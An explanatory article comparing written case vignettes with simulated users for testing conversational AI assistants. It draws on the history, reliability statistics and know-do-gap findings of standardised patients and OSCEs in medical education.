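# Static case descriptions versus simulated users in testing interactive assistants

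## What is a static case description, and what is a simulated user?

An interactive assistant helps a person through a conversation and can ask questions. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. People consult such assistants about symptoms, refunds, homework and broken code. There are two main ways to test an assistant without recruiting real people. A static case description sets out a person's whole situation in a single message, and the tester scores the assistant's answer. A simulated user is software that plays the person and reveals the situation bit by bit in conversation with the assistant.

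A static case description is a written-out situation, also called a *vignette*. *Patient factors that influence clinicians' decision making in self-management support*, a study of Dutch general practitioners and practice nurses, defines a vignette as a short written history of a fictitious patient, modelled on a realistic clinical situation. Vignettes can also describe situations in other fields, such as a customer's complaint with the order date and the shop's refund rules attached.

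A *simulated user* is software that plays the person, now usually a second language model. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) aim for an agent that can reproduce anything a particular person might do while working on a particular task with a particular system. Most simulated users in tests have the narrower job of answering the assistant's questions from a *case file*, the hidden facts about the person's situation.

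### One case in both forms

A hypothetical 58-year-old man says he has indigestion, but he may have angina, the pain or discomfort that comes when too little blood reaches the heart muscle. Mild angina can feel much like indigestion, according to the NHS's *Symptoms* page on coronary heart disease, and the British Heart Foundation's *Angina* page notes that people sometimes confuse the two. The clue is that the most common type of angina tends to come on when the heart works harder, as on a walk uphill, and goes away with rest.

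As a vignette, the case might read:

> A 58-year-old man has had a tight, burning feeling behind the breastbone on and off for three weeks. He thinks it is indigestion. It comes on when he climbs the stairs to his flat and goes away within a few minutes of sitting down. He has no pain now. Antacids have made little difference. He smokes. What should he do? (a) Carry on with remedies for indigestion. (b) Book a routine appointment some weeks ahead. (c) Get urgent medical advice today. (d) Call an ambulance now.

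The correct answer is (c). The NHS's *Angina* page directs people with chest pain that comes and goes to 111, the urgent advice line, and reserves the ambulance number for signs of a possible heart attack, such as pain that does not go away. The case therefore tests triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. An assistant that picks (a) or (b) under-triages the man, meaning that it advises less urgent care than he needs.

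For the conversation, the facts in that paragraph become the case file, and the assistant at first sees only one line from the simulated user: "I've had indigestion for about three weeks, what's good for it?" Suppose the assistant asks what he has tried. He says he has taken antacids and they haven't done much. The assistant suggests a stronger tablet, and the conversation ends. The suggestion was reasonable given what he had said, but he leaves with answer (a). Now suppose the assistant asks whether anything brings the feeling on, and he says, "The stairs up to my flat, mostly." It asks whether the feeling goes when he stops, and he says it does, after a few minutes. The assistant now has enough information to give answer (c). The stairs were in the case file both times, but the simulated user mentioned them only when asked a suitable question.

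### What changes along with the format

Turning the vignette into a conversation looks like one change. It is at least six.

| | Vignette | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| How much information the assistant gets | Every relevant fact | The opening complaint, plus whatever its questions bring out |
| Who chooses what to ask | The case writer, in advance | The assistant |
| How the facts arrive | Together, in one paragraph | Scattered over several messages |
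| Whether the statements are accurate | The case writer vouches for them | The man has his own theory and may misremember |
| Who decides when to stop | Nobody needs to | The assistant, the user or a limit on turns |
| How the tester scores the answer | Often a choice from a list | Often an answer in free text, sometimes the questions as well |

Any of the differences in these rows could explain a gap in scores between the two forms. Researchers usually start with a *matched comparison*, which runs the same cases under both methods. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) built one from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the static version, the model receives the complete case. In the encounter, it receives a one-sentence referral with the patient's age, sex and complaint, and has to question a simulated patient and request tests before it commits to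 a diagnosis. The patient and the correct diagnosis stay the same, but the amount of information, the choice of questions, how scattered the information is and when the model stops all change at once, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

Other designs test these differences separately. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of information constant and varied how the model receives it. One of their tasks is a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. They split the problem into "shards", starting with the question of how long Jay needs, and a simulated user reveals at most one shard per message. The model can also receive all the shards at once, as a bulleted list. Comparing results for the list with those for the original wording shows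 the effect of rewriting the problem, while comparing the list with the conversation shows the effect of spreading the information across messages. Two other formats add reminders. One restates every shard in a final message, and the other repeats all earlier shards each time it adds a new one.

Scattering information across a conversation can matter even when the user volunteers all of it. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beginner who wants a stock tracker in Excel, then asks for barcode scanning, a link to the payment system, synchronisation between several shops and demand forecasting. At the end, the user asks for a timetable to build it all in a couple of months. Each request looks like a small step from the last, and the assistant has to notice that together they make a large software project.

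*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the choice of questions. It represents a task as a set of variables, some known and some hidden, with logical constraints between them. A set of hidden variables is sufficient if learning their values always fixes the answer, and *k* is the size of the smallest sufficient set. In the paper's example, a guessing game, the player knows only that the animal can swim, and the candidates are shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. Three traits (gills, egg-laying and feathers) separate all four, so *k* is 3, although a question about gills settles the answer at once if the animal is a shark. In the indigestion case, *k* is roughly 2, because the assistant needs to learn that exertion brings the pain on, which rules out the antacids, and that the pain passes with rest, which rules out the ambulance.

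This lets Huang and colleagues record what they call final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model has gathered by the end determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. The measure distinguishes an assistant that never asked about exertion from one that heard about the stairs and still recommended antacids. It also identifies lucky guesses, such as when an assistant that sends every man over 50 with indigestion for urgent advice gets this case right without asking him anything.

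Studies use different rules for ending a conversation. In the encounters of Ravenda and colleagues, the model ends the conversation by naming a diagnosis, which it must do after 50 turns. In the design of Laban and colleagues, the assistant may attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation continues until an attempt is right or the shards run out. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user ends the conversation when satisfied with the work or after 30 messages. The case of the man with indigestion would be a different test under each rule. An assistant that recommends antacids too early fails under the first rule with no chance to correct itself, but under the second it would hear about the stairs later and could change its answer.

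In a vignette, it is easy to overlook whether the user's own account is accurate. "He thinks it is indigestion" marks indigestion as the man's opinion, but in a conversation he simply asserts it. The case writer has also turned his experience into orderly clinical prose. A simulated user's account can still be accurate and orderly, and *VeriSim* (2026) criticises existing medical simulations for an "idealized patient" who gives an accurate, coherent and complete history as soon as someone asks. With such a patient, the first three rows of the table change and the fourth hardly does.

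Scoring is the row that has least to do with conversation. In a *forced choice* the assistant picks from listed options, like the four above; in a *free response* it answers in its own words. Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys in clinical research*, make the same distinction between closed and open questions to people, and note that open answers give more detail and take more work to analyse. Either kind of answer can be used with either kind of case. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* ran neurosurgical examination questions as vignettes, with and without the multiple-choice options, and also as conversations. A tester who moves from a multiple-choice vignette to a free-response conversation changes both the kind of case and the kind of answer. The options can influence the answer, because a list that includes an ambulance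 hints that the problem may be more than indigestion.

### Between the two poles

Several forms of test lie between the complete vignette and the free conversation. The closest to the complete vignette is a vignette presented in stages. *ASCENT* (2026) divides questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination into steps, starting with the chief complaint and then adding the physical examination, imaging and other results. At each step, the model can still see the earlier findings. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* describes a similar test for human practitioners, in which the examiner notes the practitioner's response at each stage before adding information. In both tests, the facts arrive in stages whether or not the examinee asks for them.

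Medical educators have a variant that gives the learner some control over how the information is revealed. *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* distinguishes the "whole case", which displays all relevant information at once, from the "serial cue" case, which the learner works through step by step. In *Learning clinical reasoning*, the serial-cue version put each test or examination on its own card, and students chose cards from a menu until they were ready to give a diagnosis. Students controlled the order and the stopping point, but the menu listed what they could ask about.

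A fixed script of user messages looks much more like a conversation. MT-Bench, an early and widely used benchmark for language models, consists of 80 two-turn dialogues whose follow-up questions the designers wrote in advance. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how such a script differs from an interactive test. In an interactive test, the next user message is drawn from a distribution $P(q_{t+1} \mid h_t, r_t)$, where $h_t$ is the conversation so far and $r_t$ is the assistant's latest reply. In a fixed script, the reply doesn't affect the next message, which was already written.

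When a simulated patient follows a fixed script, asking questions doesn't get the assistant any more information. Suppose the man with indigestion is scripted to give his opening complaint, then say that antacids don't help, then mention the stairs. If the assistant immediately asks what brings the pain on, he says that antacids don't help, which doesn't answer the question. If the assistant asks nothing, he still mentions the stairs. If the script's writer leaves the stairs out, no question can uncover them.

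Recording the user's side of a real or simulated conversation and replaying it to another assistant does not solve the problem, because the user's messages depend heavily on what the original assistant said. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of models where one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in its own live conversation. When they replayed the passing model's user messages to the failing model, its verdict changed to a pass in 45.8% of cases. When they replayed the failing model's user messages to the passing model, its verdict changed to a fail in 54.2% of cases. Run-to-run variation explains little of this, since only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received its own earlier user messages again.

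The distinction between a script and a *reactive* simulated user, whose next message depends on the assistant's reply, is not perfectly sharp. Chen and colleagues class the snowball design of Laban and colleagues as non-reactive, but *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) lists it as dynamic. In that design, the simulated user picks whichever shard best fits the conversation. The assistant's replies therefore affect the order of the shards but not their content, because an assistant that keeps failing will eventually receive every shard without asking for any.

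A fully reactive simulated user also makes the content of its replies depend on the questions asked. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), the simulated patient sees the complete case record, but the system under test does not. The patient answers only the question asked and may not state facts from outside the record. Its manner of speaking is a separate setting, so a tester can make the patient curt or rambling without changing the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues point out that a talkative patient who revealed the whole script in reply to one open question would turn the encounter back into the static test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) instead gives the case file to a "gatekeeper", a model that acts as the patient, laboratory and X-ray department and refuses vague requests.

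In medicine, people simulated patients long before software could. A *standardised patient* is a person trained to portray the same case in the same way to every examinee, for instance in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of timed stations. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017) date the practice to 1964 in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, and describe a continuum in how freely the person responds. In high-stakes examinations, the portrayal must be highly repeatable for fairness. In teaching, the same person may respond more freely, and many then prefer the word "simulated". They also distinguish the job from acting, because the performance serves the examinee's learning or assessment rather than entertaining an audience. Developers of AI systems now use both people and software to play patients. *Towards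 Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports tests with AI patients who speak aloud, and a separate study in which professional patient actors worked from written scenario packs.

The real user is furthest from the vignette and has no case file. Nobody wrote down in advance that the stairs matter, and the man himself may never have made the connection. The tester therefore has to get the right answer from somewhere else, such as a later diagnosis.

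### Why testers use each method

A major advantage of vignettes is exact control. Payton and Gould (2022), in *Vignette Research Methodology*, describe the factorial vignette, which adds or changes one characteristic of a base case and keeps every other word the same. They used it to find out which risk factors lead doctors to start antibiotics in newborns. With the indigestion case, a tester could delete the sentence about the stairs, or make the man 28, and attribute any consistent change in the answers to that edit. Vignettes also cost little, and a tester can give thousands of assistants the same text. Their weakness, according to Bianchini and colleagues, is that a vignette is a static description that summarises and standardises the clinical information.

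Balog and Zhai argue that a fixed test set is already a simple form of user simulation, one that leaves its assumptions about the user unstated. On this view, the indigestion vignette simulates a man who knows which facts matter and states them all in his first message.

Testing an assistant in conversation is useful because it has to ask questions, listen and judge when it has heard enough. Real people make this test most faithful, but they are expensive. Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 on 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models, most of them over 20 minutes long. They note that such studies are hard to repeat because the pool of users changes from one round to the next. A simulated user can present the same case file to every assistant, at any time and for a small fraction of the cost. But the simulated user is itself a language model, so the assistant's score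 depends partly on how that second model behaves.

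## How did medicine make actors into a reliable examination?

Medical schools have a similar problem with human actors, because a student's mark depends partly on how the person playing the patient behaves. They have worked on this problem since 1963, when Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, trained an artist's model named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. McWilliams learned the physical signs of the disease and the anxiety of the real patient Barrows based the role on. She also filled in a checklist of what each student did.

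Barrows got the idea of simulated patients partly from a real patient in a neurology board examination, according to UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*. The patient told him afterward that one candidate had been hostile and rough, so he had "fixed" the candidate by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. If a patient could fake a sign, an actor could learn to do it too. Many colleagues disliked the idea. Medical schools around the country complained to Barrows's dean, and people who invited him to lecture on neurology often asked him not to mention simulated patients.

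### From the bedside to the circuit

Clinical examinations at the time relied on the "long case", in which the candidate examined a single real patient, and the "viva", an unstructured oral. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (Rangiah, 2026) grants that these methods could test depth and clinical reasoning. But each candidate met a different patient and different examiners, so an easy patient or a lenient examiner could decide the result. *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (Newble, 2004) recounts that the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States dropped its clinical oral after finding that examiners' marks correlated poorly.

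Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary remedy in 1975. Students rotated through five-minute stations on a hospital ward, and every student did the same task at a given station. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, traces part of the format to the "steeplechase", a histology test in Dublin in which all the students moved along the same row of microscopes. Gleeson, who had sat that test, joined Harden in Dundee in 1975 and coined the name OSCE two years later. The first examination under that name had 20 stations, and more than 100 final-year students in Dundee took it in a single morning in June 1977.

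Licensing bodies were slow to adopt standardised patients. The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (2014) dates the first Canadian licensing examination that used them to 1992 and the American one to 2004. The American examination, which had 12 encounters of 15 minutes each, stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed.

### How a station works

Stations usually last 5 to 10 minutes, and *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Khan, Gaunt and colleagues, 2013) recommends 14 to 18 of them. Organisers choose the tasks from a "blueprint", a grid with skills such as history taking on one axis and medical problems on the other, to help them cover the syllabus evenly.

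The actor's script is the case file. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) describes a station that is almost the reverse of the indigestion case. A man in his forties has chest pain and fears a heart attack, but the diagnosis is acid reflux. Before entering, the candidate reads a short description that includes the main complaint. The actor opens with that complaint and his worry about it. He mentions his cardiac risk factors, past illnesses, diet and weight only if the candidate asks. Giving a fact only in reply to a suitable question is called *information gating*. The script also has a timed cue for the actor to ask the candidate his own questions at nine minutes.

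A good script also covers questions whose answer is no. An early brief from Harden's group, for a 23-year-old nurse with sudden breathlessness, specifies that she has had no cough, phlegm or chest pain and has no relevant family history. Without those lines, one actor might improvise a cough and another might not.

The amount of training varies between examinations. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a Korean examination in which actors with more than five years' experience had two hours of instruction on their scenario and at least two hours of rehearsal. The Swiss federal licensing examination involves much more preparation. *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part* (Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes five days of national meetings at which trainers agree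 on details such as how a patient reacts to pain, and film a model performance of every scenario. Local actors then train from the films in two sessions of two hours. During the examination, observers watch through one-way mirrors or a video feed.

An examiner usually scores the encounter, though some OSCEs leave this to the actor. A *checklist* gives credit for specific actions, such as asking about smoking, and the Korean cases had about 20 items each. A *global rating* is one overall judgement. Many schools collect both and use the global rating to set the pass mark. Examiners rate each candidate as a pass, borderline or fail, and the average checklist score of the borderline candidates becomes the pass mark for that station.

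### Why one case is not enough

*Reliability* is the degree to which a test would rank examinees the same way if repeated with other cases or raters. The OSCE's designers expected inconsistent examiners to be the main threat to reliability, and checklists did bring examiners' marks closer together. But according to Newble, later research found that *case specificity* was a much bigger problem. Case specificity means that a candidate's performance on one case is a very poor predictor of performance on the next, even when the two are similar.

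Researchers measured this with generalizability theory, a method that the psychologist Lee Cronbach developed for splitting the variation in scores into its sources. Some candidates are better than others across all stations, which is the variation an examiner wants to detect. Some stations are harder for everybody, but that does not change the ranking if everybody sits the same ones. What remains is each candidate's unexpectedly good or bad results at particular stations, mixed with examiners' quirks and plain chance. For an examination with $n$ stations, the coefficient is

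$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e/n}$$

where $\sigma^2_p$ is the true variance between candidates and $\sigma^2_e$ is the error variance at a single station. Adding stations shrinks the error term because good and bad luck average out. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking contained no error.

The error at one station can be very large. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, examined 278 students in Mexico City at 18 stations. They estimated a true variance between students of 17.7 and an error variance per station of 187.4, more than ten times as much. With 18 stations, the formula gives

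$$G = \frac{17.7}{17.7 + 187.4/18} \approx 0.63$$

Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.93, but with these variances an examination would need around 140 stations to reach that. The lower figure also fits better with the earlier end-of-course and licensing examinations they cite, which had coefficients from 0.51 to 0.78.

*Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* (Marwaha, 2011) reports reliability coefficients from 0.4 to 0.85 across the wider literature, with most between 0.5 and 0.6. Many educators want at least 0.8 for an examination that decides careers. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) pooled 188 values of Cronbach's alpha, a closely related measure, from 39 studies. The average was 0.66 across stations and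 0.78 across the items within a station, so candidates were more consistent within a case than across cases.

Even the same examination can vary a great deal in reliability from year to year. *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination* (2026) followed a nuclear medicine residency's examination, which had at most six stations. Alpha was 0.76 in 2020 and 0.05 in 2023, although most pairs of examiners agreed well. The stations were easy every year, which probably left little true variance between residents, and alpha is unstable when that variance is small.

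#### How many stations would it take?

Suppose an examination has eight stations and a reliability of 0.55. That is the pooled alpha for physical therapy OSCEs in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* (2021). The Spearman-Brown formula, which follows from the coefficient above, gives the factor $k$ by which to lengthen a test to raise its reliability from $R$ to a target $R^*$:

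$$k = \frac{R^*(1-R)}{R(1-R^*)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.45}{0.55 \times 0.20} \approx 3.27$$

Eight times 3.27 is 26.2, so the examination needs 27 stations. The calculation assumes that the new stations resemble the old ones in difficulty and in how well they separate candidates.

| Stations | Reliability | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 0.55 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
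| 16 | 0.71 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 27 | 0.80 | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| 59 | 0.90 | 9 hours 50 minutes |

Newble says an OSCE used on its own needs four to eight hours of testing time, which agrees with the fourth row. An examination with a higher initial coefficient needs far fewer stations. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.7 for eight surgical stations and projects that 14 would be needed to exceed 0.8, but this estimate is based on only 13 candidates. Another option is to make stations longer, so that each provides more evidence. Marwaha cites one examination that exceeded 0.8 with 38 stations of four and a half minutes, and recommends considering eight stations spread over four hours.

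Medical schools cannot run the longer examinations in this table, because candidates and examiners get tired. Fatigue does not affect a language model, so a tester can give an interactive assistant hundreds of cases.

Park and colleagues considered adding checklist items to each case as a cheaper way to raise reliability. Their examination gave 439 students eight cases each, and the reliability coefficient was close to 0.70 on all four days. The cases differed little in average difficulty, and Park and colleagues concluded that extra items would help more than extra cases. But average difficulty does not measure case specificity, which appears in the interaction between student and case. That interaction was larger than the true variance between students on each of the four days, so more items about breast pain would not show how a student handles a backache.

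Reliability is lower still when candidates are judged against a fixed standard. A candidate could fail on a hard set of stations but pass on an easier one, so differences in difficulty also count as error. By this measure, the Korean examination's reliability was between 0.56 and 0.59.

### When actors depart from the script

Actors can add error of their own. Baig and colleagues looked for it in a ten-station OSCE that 142 foreign-trained doctors took in Alberta, Canada, to compete for residency places. There were too many candidates for one circuit, so the organisers ran four parallel tracks, each with a different actor for the same case. The researchers filmed four stations, one of them at two sites. They chose six encounters per actor, from the beginning, middle and end of the morning and afternoon sessions. Two physicians compared the films with the script, item by item, and a third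 settled disagreements.

The actors' words mostly matched from track to track, but their facial expressions often differed. Most actors also withheld information until asked, as instructed. In 24 encounters, the actors playing men with chest pain volunteered part of their history only once. Actors did much worse at a station about a woman with acute abdominal pain. The diagnosis was ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb, and the gynaecological history is an important clue. Actors volunteered that history in 20 of 36 encounters. One did so in all six of her encounters, while two others each did so in one of six. Only one of the six actors volunteered details of the presenting complaint, but she did so in every encounter.

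Baig and colleagues summarise overall accuracy as 42% to 89%, but these totals are misleading and less informative than the individual items, because they count volunteered facts as accurate portrayal. In a station about a father's memory loss, five of the nine items recorded whether the actor gave information without being asked, so an actor who followed the script perfectly would have scored 44%. In the abdominal pain station, the actor who volunteered the most information had the highest total, 72%.

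An earlier study by Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues, which Baig and colleagues cite, found portrayals 93% accurate overall but only 79% accurate for physical examination findings. Accuracy there was worst at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth encounter and then fell. Baig and colleagues found no such pattern.

The Swiss results are better. Trainers watched 1,803 encounters over five examinations between 2016 and 2021, and they judged the portrayal unsatisfactory no more than 5% of the time on any item. But most of the trainers were rating actors they or their colleagues had trained. They also used the same general criteria for every case, which may miss a slip such as an actor giving a gynaecological history unprompted.

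How much a slip matters depends on who benefits from it. If one actor gives away a clue to every candidate, the station becomes easier but the ranking may hardly change. If only one of four actors does so, candidates in that actor's track gain marks for reasons unrelated to their skill. An actor who slips only when tired adds error to only some candidates' scores. A clue worth 20 marks out of 100 at one of ten stations would add 2 marks to a candidate's average, and the standard deviation of the Mexican students' averages was only 5.7. Baig and colleagues could not measure the actual effect in Alberta because they did not have permission to use the candidates' scores.

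### Thoroughness, artificiality and cost

Critics argue that checklists reward thoroughness over judgement. Marwaha, a psychiatrist, observes that senior clinicians are often not thorough but can quickly find what matters in a patient's account. On a checklist, they lose marks for the questions they rightly skip. Newble describes a related fault, "trivialization", in which checklist writers include what is easy to define and leave out things that matter as much or more. Students who get hold of the list may rehearse its items instead of learning the skill.

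The usual reply is to use global ratings, which let examiners credit a doctor who reaches the right answer by a route not on the checklist. Newble reports that trained assessors' global ratings can be at least as reliable as checklists, and prefers a mixture of the two. Marwaha accepts the evidence but points out that global ratings give examiners back the discretion that people criticised in the long case. I think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because a candidate in an OSCE faces a dozen or more examiners and no single one has much influence.

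Artificiality is a harder problem. A ten-minute station tests only a fragment of a consultation, and its instructions often tell the candidate which part of the problem to work on. Marwaha argues that finding the important thread in a disordered story is the skill that senior psychiatrists need. Actors also cannot convincingly imitate some signs of mental illness, such as disordered thought. Studies in general medicine found that doctors could not tell trained actors from real patients, which supports the realism of the portrayal but does not address the complaint about short, narrow tasks. Harden himself suggested keeping a long case alongside the stations.

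The cost is mostly people's time. Park and colleagues estimate that adding two cases to the Korean examination would take another 32 physician examiners and 8 actors. Newble suggests combining the OSCE with a written paper, which covers more topics per hour. At one medical school, a 90-minute OSCE had a reliability of about 0.6, a 90-minute written test had 0.8, and the two combined had 0.8. However, the combined mark depends less on how candidates deal with a patient. Marwaha cites a comparison in psychiatry in which an OSCE took fewer staff hours than long cases, so OSCEs are not always the more expensive choice.

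The long case may also have been less unreliable than its critics thought. Marwaha's review concludes that long-case examinations are at least as reliable as OSCEs for the same testing time, from one to four hours. This fits van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's argument in *Assessing professional competence* that reliability comes from sampling widely and does not depend on standardisation. On this view, the old examination's main weakness was that it used so few patients. Standardised patients still make the comparison between candidates fairer, and examiners know in advance which facts a good history should uncover.

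## Do doctors perform differently on written cases and with standardised patients?

Candidates in an OSCE know they are being examined. To see how doctors work on an ordinary day, researchers send standardised patients into clinics unannounced, and some also give the same doctors the same case as a vignette. Doctors in American clinics scored slightly lower on the vignettes than with the standardised patients, but doctors in China and India usually did far better on the vignettes.

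### Small differences in American clinics

John Peabody, a physician and health researcher in San Francisco, led the American work. The first trial, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), took place at two medical centres for military veterans. Peabody's team chose ten doctors at random at each centre, and each doctor saw eight actors, who portrayed simple and complex versions of four common problems: low back pain, diabetes, chronic lung disease and coronary artery disease. After each visit, the actor filled in a checklist of what the doctor had done. The team also scored the medical record of the visit and, several weeks later, the doctor's answers to a matching vignette. Each score was the percentage of quality criteria that the doctor met, such as asking a relevant question or ordering the right test. Doctors averaged 76.2% with the actors, 71.0%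 on the vignettes and 65.6% according to their records.

*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors and added two large private medical centres. Average scores were 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% from the records. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* (2004) looked only at preventive care, such as vaccination and cancer screening, in 480 visits to 71 doctors. Doctors completed 57% of the items with actors and 54% on vignettes, but the records showed only 46%.

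Peabody's team concluded that vignettes were a fair and much cheaper substitute for actors. Vignette scores were closer to the actors' scores than scores from medical records were, for every condition, site and level of training. In the preventive-care study, performance ranged from 40% to 67% across sites, and vignettes predicted this variation about as well as the actors did.

But medical records are a weak standard of comparison. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) cites another study by Peabody in which the records were wrong about the doctor's diagnosis 43% of the time. Vignette scores also matched scores with actors less closely in an earlier study of preventive care, *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* (Dresselhaus, Peabody and colleagues, 2000). On its seven preventive items, doctors scored 61.7% with actors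 but 48.3% on vignettes.

All of these comparisons depend on the actors remembering the visits correctly. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002) tested this with recorders disguised as pens. A trained abstractor compared transcripts of 40 visits with the actors' checklists, and the two agreed on 91% of 1,258 items. The actors gave credit for 95% of the things that the recordings showed doctors had done, and withheld it for 85% of the things doctors hadn't done. The recordings could not confirm most of the physical examination, so the researchers left out another 287 items.

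The actors' mistakes tended to favour the doctors, because their instructions were to give the benefit of the doubt. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the actor had credited something that was not in the recording. That would raise a doctor's score by around 3 percentage points (two thirds of 9%, minus one third of 9%). The 2004 comparison drew on the same pool of 144 doctors, so generous scoring by the actors could account for more than half of its 5-point difference.

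### The know-do gap

Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. They trained 21 local people for two weeks to visit clinics in three provinces and complain of a fever and "cough that is not getting better". If the doctor asked, the patient said that the cough had lasted two to three weeks and reported night sweats and a loss of appetite and weight. These are classic symptoms of tuberculosis. The study counted a case as correctly managed if the doctor ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referred the patient to a higher-level facility. This standard was lenient, because doctors who also prescribed useless or harmful drugs still counted as correct.

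Doctors in village clinics and township health centres managed about 36% of these visits correctly. When the researchers returned some weeks later with the same case as a vignette, the figure was 81%, or 45 percentage points higher. The doctors were also less likely to prescribe antibiotics on the vignette. (The paper's overall figure for the visits is 41%, but this includes county hospitals, whose doctors did not take the vignette.)

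Researchers call this difference the *know-do gap*, the gap between what providers know they should do and what they do in practice. They estimate it by subtracting the score with standardised patients from the score on vignettes. Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, had already found a large gap among private providers in Delhi. Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, compared the two studies and found that providers ordered X-rays or sputum tests more often on vignettes than with standardised patients, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

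The American studies contradict Sylvia and colleagues' claim that every comparison of vignettes with standardised patients has found a know-do gap. In a later study in rural Sichuan, China, *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested doctors on diabetes and angina and found a gap in diagnosis only for diabetes. Township doctors diagnosed type 2 diabetes far more often on the vignette than with standardised patients, but they diagnosed angina about equally rarely under both methods. Most of them didn't recognise angina even on the vignette, so they had little knowledge they could fail to apply. Their treatment of angina was still worse with the standardised patients.

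| Study | What the researchers scored | Vignette | Standardised patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* | Quality criteria met | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Peabody and colleagues | Quality criteria met | 68% | 73% |
| *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* | Preventive items completed | 54% | 57% |
| Sylvia and colleagues, village and township doctors | Tuberculosis managed correctly | 81% | 36% |
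| Meng and colleagues, township doctors | Type 2 diabetes diagnosed | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Meng and colleagues, township doctors | Angina diagnosed | 23.8% | 25.5% |

### Why the gap is so large in some places

In the Chinese studies, doctors had to ask for the facts in both the vignettes and the visits, so easier access to facts in the vignettes can't be the whole explanation for the gaps. In the study by Sylvia and colleagues, two interviewers gave the vignette. One acted the patient, while the other gave instructions and wrote down what happened. They told the doctor to proceed as with a real patient, who would answer any question. Meng and colleagues did the same, and used one script for both the vignettes and the visits. These "vignettes" were conversations with information gating, and had more in common with an OSCE station than with a case written out in full.

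The American vignettes also gave doctors information in stages. According to UCSF, the doctor saw the patient on a computer and followed the normal sequence of a visit. *Clinical Utility of Definitive Drug–Drug Interaction Testing in Primary Care* describes a similar vignette, in which doctors request the history, an examination and tests before they make a diagnosis. These studies of doctors mostly do not measure the effect of missing information, which is an obvious possible explanation when a language model scores lower in conversation than on a complete written case.

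Doctors may still have had less information in the clinic because they asked for less. In the visits that Sylvia and colleagues arranged, doctors asked only 35% of the history questions that experts considered essential. The patients would have answered the rest, so we still have to explain why the doctors didn't do what they knew they should.

#### Effort and money

Overwork is unlikely to explain the difference. When the standardised patients arrived at the village and township clinics, no more than about one other patient was waiting on average, and visits lasted around 11 minutes.

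Financial incentives are a more plausible explanation. Sylvia and colleagues point out that Chinese providers' pay was linked to drug sales, so they had a reason to treat patients themselves instead of referring them. The vignettes removed this incentive because nobody bought any drugs. Providers also didn't need to persuade the patient, because the interviewers promised that the patient would follow every instruction.

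Daniels and colleagues looked for evidence of a profit motive among providers in the Indian cities of Mumbai and Patna. Some of their standardised patients carried a laboratory report showing tuberculosis and told the provider that they couldn't interpret it. A provider who cared only about revenue could have ignored the report and kept selling other treatments, but providers handled these cases better than the ones without a report. Daniels and colleagues conclude that money cannot be the only reason for misdiagnosis. This is reasonable but not certain, because a provider motivated by money might still have acted on the report for fear that the next doctor would read it.

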